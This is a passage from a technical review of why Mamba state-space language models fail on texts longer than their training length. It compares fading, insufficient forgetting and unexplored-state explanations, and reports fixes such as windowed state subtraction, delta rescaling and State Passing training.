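If retained content causes the failure, removing it should help. The researchers tried two ways of doing this without training. In one, they multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75. The change to a single retention factor is tiny, but it adds up to a loss of 18% of a token's write after 2,000 tokens and 96% after 32,000. The other method subtracts everything older than a fixed window from the state:

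    h_window = h_t - (retention since token t - r) h_(t-r)

Because the state is a weighted sum of past writes, this leaves exactly what the last r tokens contributed.

Both methods reduced the loss on long texts, but the first also made predictions on short texts worse. The first method is also weaker evidence about forgetting, since reducing B shrinks the state even if the layer forgets nothing. The window is a better test because it removes old content without changing the weights of recent tokens. The lower loss with the window shows that old content was hurting predictions.

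An earlier project, also called LongMamba, divided delta by a constant, which reduces forgetting, and this helped on long texts too. The table of steady inputs suggests why both more and less forgetting can help. In an entry that hardly forgets, a smaller delta has practically no effect on retention, but it weakens each write and so keeps the state from growing. *Stuffed Mamba* criticizes this approach because it weakens the writes of all tokens, including important ones. Yet in the heads that retain nearly everything, weaker writes may be why it works. Scaling A down would not help these heads, since they would still accumulate at full strength.

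#### Why training doesn't teach forgetting

The proposed cause is a state that is too large for the training texts. If everything in a training text fits in the state, the model can predict well without erasing anything. In one run with texts of 512 tokens, the model's retrieval improved within that length as training went on but got worse beyond it.

The researchers also trained models of six sizes on different text lengths and fed each one prompts of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss never rose above twice its maximum loss within the training length. The minimum training length grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the state, by about 5,200 tokens per million numbers. By this rule, the 780-million-parameter model, whose state has 19.3 million numbers, would need training texts of about 95,000 tokens. It did not learn to forget when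 trained on shorter texts, but the researchers lacked the resources to train it at 128,000 tokens or more.

Learning to forget didn't prevent long-range retrieval. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. The filler in that test is repetitive, so the model has little else to store.

The state's mean and variance rose sharply in some heads beyond the training length, mostly because of a few channels, but the prompt consisted entirely of newlines. Many Mamba-2 heads take unusually large steps at newlines, so ordinary text may affect the same heads differently. Lu and colleagues' norms come from books and mathematical texts, so they are better evidence that states grow in normal use.

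### States that never occurred in training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a more general explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. A model trained on short texts, always starting from an empty state, learns to work with the states that arise in those texts. In longer texts, the state drifts to values that did not arise in training, and predictions fail. Too little forgetting could cause this drift, but under this hypothesis a large state does no harm if training included similar states.

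They found, as *Stuffed Mamba* did, that training on longer texts helps and that prolonged training on short texts hurts. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer texts only after it had trained on more than 7.5 times the standard amount of data for its size. Both explanations fit this result, since a model could gradually lose the ability to forget or become too specialized in the states of short texts.

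They also measured how much the start of a text affects predictions at the end. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's predicted probabilities with and without the first t tokens, and ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1. In texts of 8,192 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model had high values even when t was small, so removing a few tokens from the beginning changed its predictions a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early tokens have faded away, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model retains their content. Any small change might strongly affect the predictions of a model in an unfamiliar state.

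#### Starting training from a used state

To test their hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

| Starting state in the extra training | Result on texts of up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slight improvement in the 370M model, none in the 780M and 1.3B models |
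| Random noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the 370M and 780M models, failure in the 1.3B model |
| Final state of an unrelated text (State Passing) | All models worked |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | All models worked |

The models handled long texts better when their starting states more closely resembled real ones. Continuing the same text worked little better than State Passing, so the models didn't need training on long documents. After 500 training steps with State Passing, they worked on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

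These results count against the strict version of *Stuffed Mamba*'s claim that a model learns to forget only if its training texts exceed a minimum length. The extra training used texts no longer than before. However, a state carried over from another text already contains old information, so training from it may teach the model to forget, as a longer text would.

The size of the state supports Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's explanation more specifically. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. After State Passing, the spread stayed almost constant, but the state was larger than in the original model at nearly all positions. So the original model failed because its state kept changing after the training length, not simply because the state was large.

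The extra training also helped with tasks that need distant information. When the researchers trained the 780-million-parameter model on passkey tasks of 2,048 tokens, with matched noise as the starting state, it retrieved every passkey at 256,000 tokens. In a test of copying 300 tokens after training on 50 to 100, State Passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

Azizi and colleagues tried similar training, in which each part of a text starts from the final state of the part before. It lowered the perplexity of Mamba2-780M at 64,000 tokens from 378 to 5.16, close to the 5.00 they got by rescaling delta. On passkeys it reached only 5.7%, compared with 91.3% for rescaling. But they had trained this model on books, whereas their usual passkey procedure trains the factors on the task itself, so the low score doesn't show that this training is worse for memory.

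### What fading can and can't explain

The three explanations concern different failures. Fading explains why a model can't retrieve a passkey from far back, and the weights that Ben-Kish and colleagues measured in Mamba-1 show this fading directly. But it doesn't explain a perplexity in the thousands. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu note that a model that used only its most recent tokens, up to the training length, would still predict reasonably well. If the only problem were that old content faded, Mamba would behave much like that model. So interference from old content, unfamiliar states or both must contribute to the collapse of ordinary predictions.

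MambaExtend's success fits all of these explanations, because a smaller delta preserves distant tokens, reduces accumulation in heads that hardly forget, and keeps the state closer to its size in training. So lower perplexity after rescaling delta doesn't confirm that distant tokens had been fading too fast.

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 may also fail for different reasons. Most of the direct evidence for fading comes from Mamba-1, while most of the evidence for too little forgetting comes from Mamba-2, whose state is about eight times as large in a model of similar size. The results of multiplying A by a constant fit this pattern, since faster forgetting helped Mamba-2 and hurt Mamba-1. Within one model, some heads may also forget too quickly and others too slowly, in which case no single factor per layer could correct both.

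State Passing could help test whether the model fails on long texts because it forgets too little or because it reaches unfamiliar states. It trains the whole model, so the model may learn to forget more, to read unfamiliar states better, or both. Researchers could repeat the extra training while holding A and each token's delta at their values in the original model. Fixing only the weights that compute delta would not be enough, because changes in lower layers could still alter delta. If the retrained model worked on long texts, it would have learned to use the new states without forgetting any faster. If it still failed, changes in delta or A would be necessary for the improvement.
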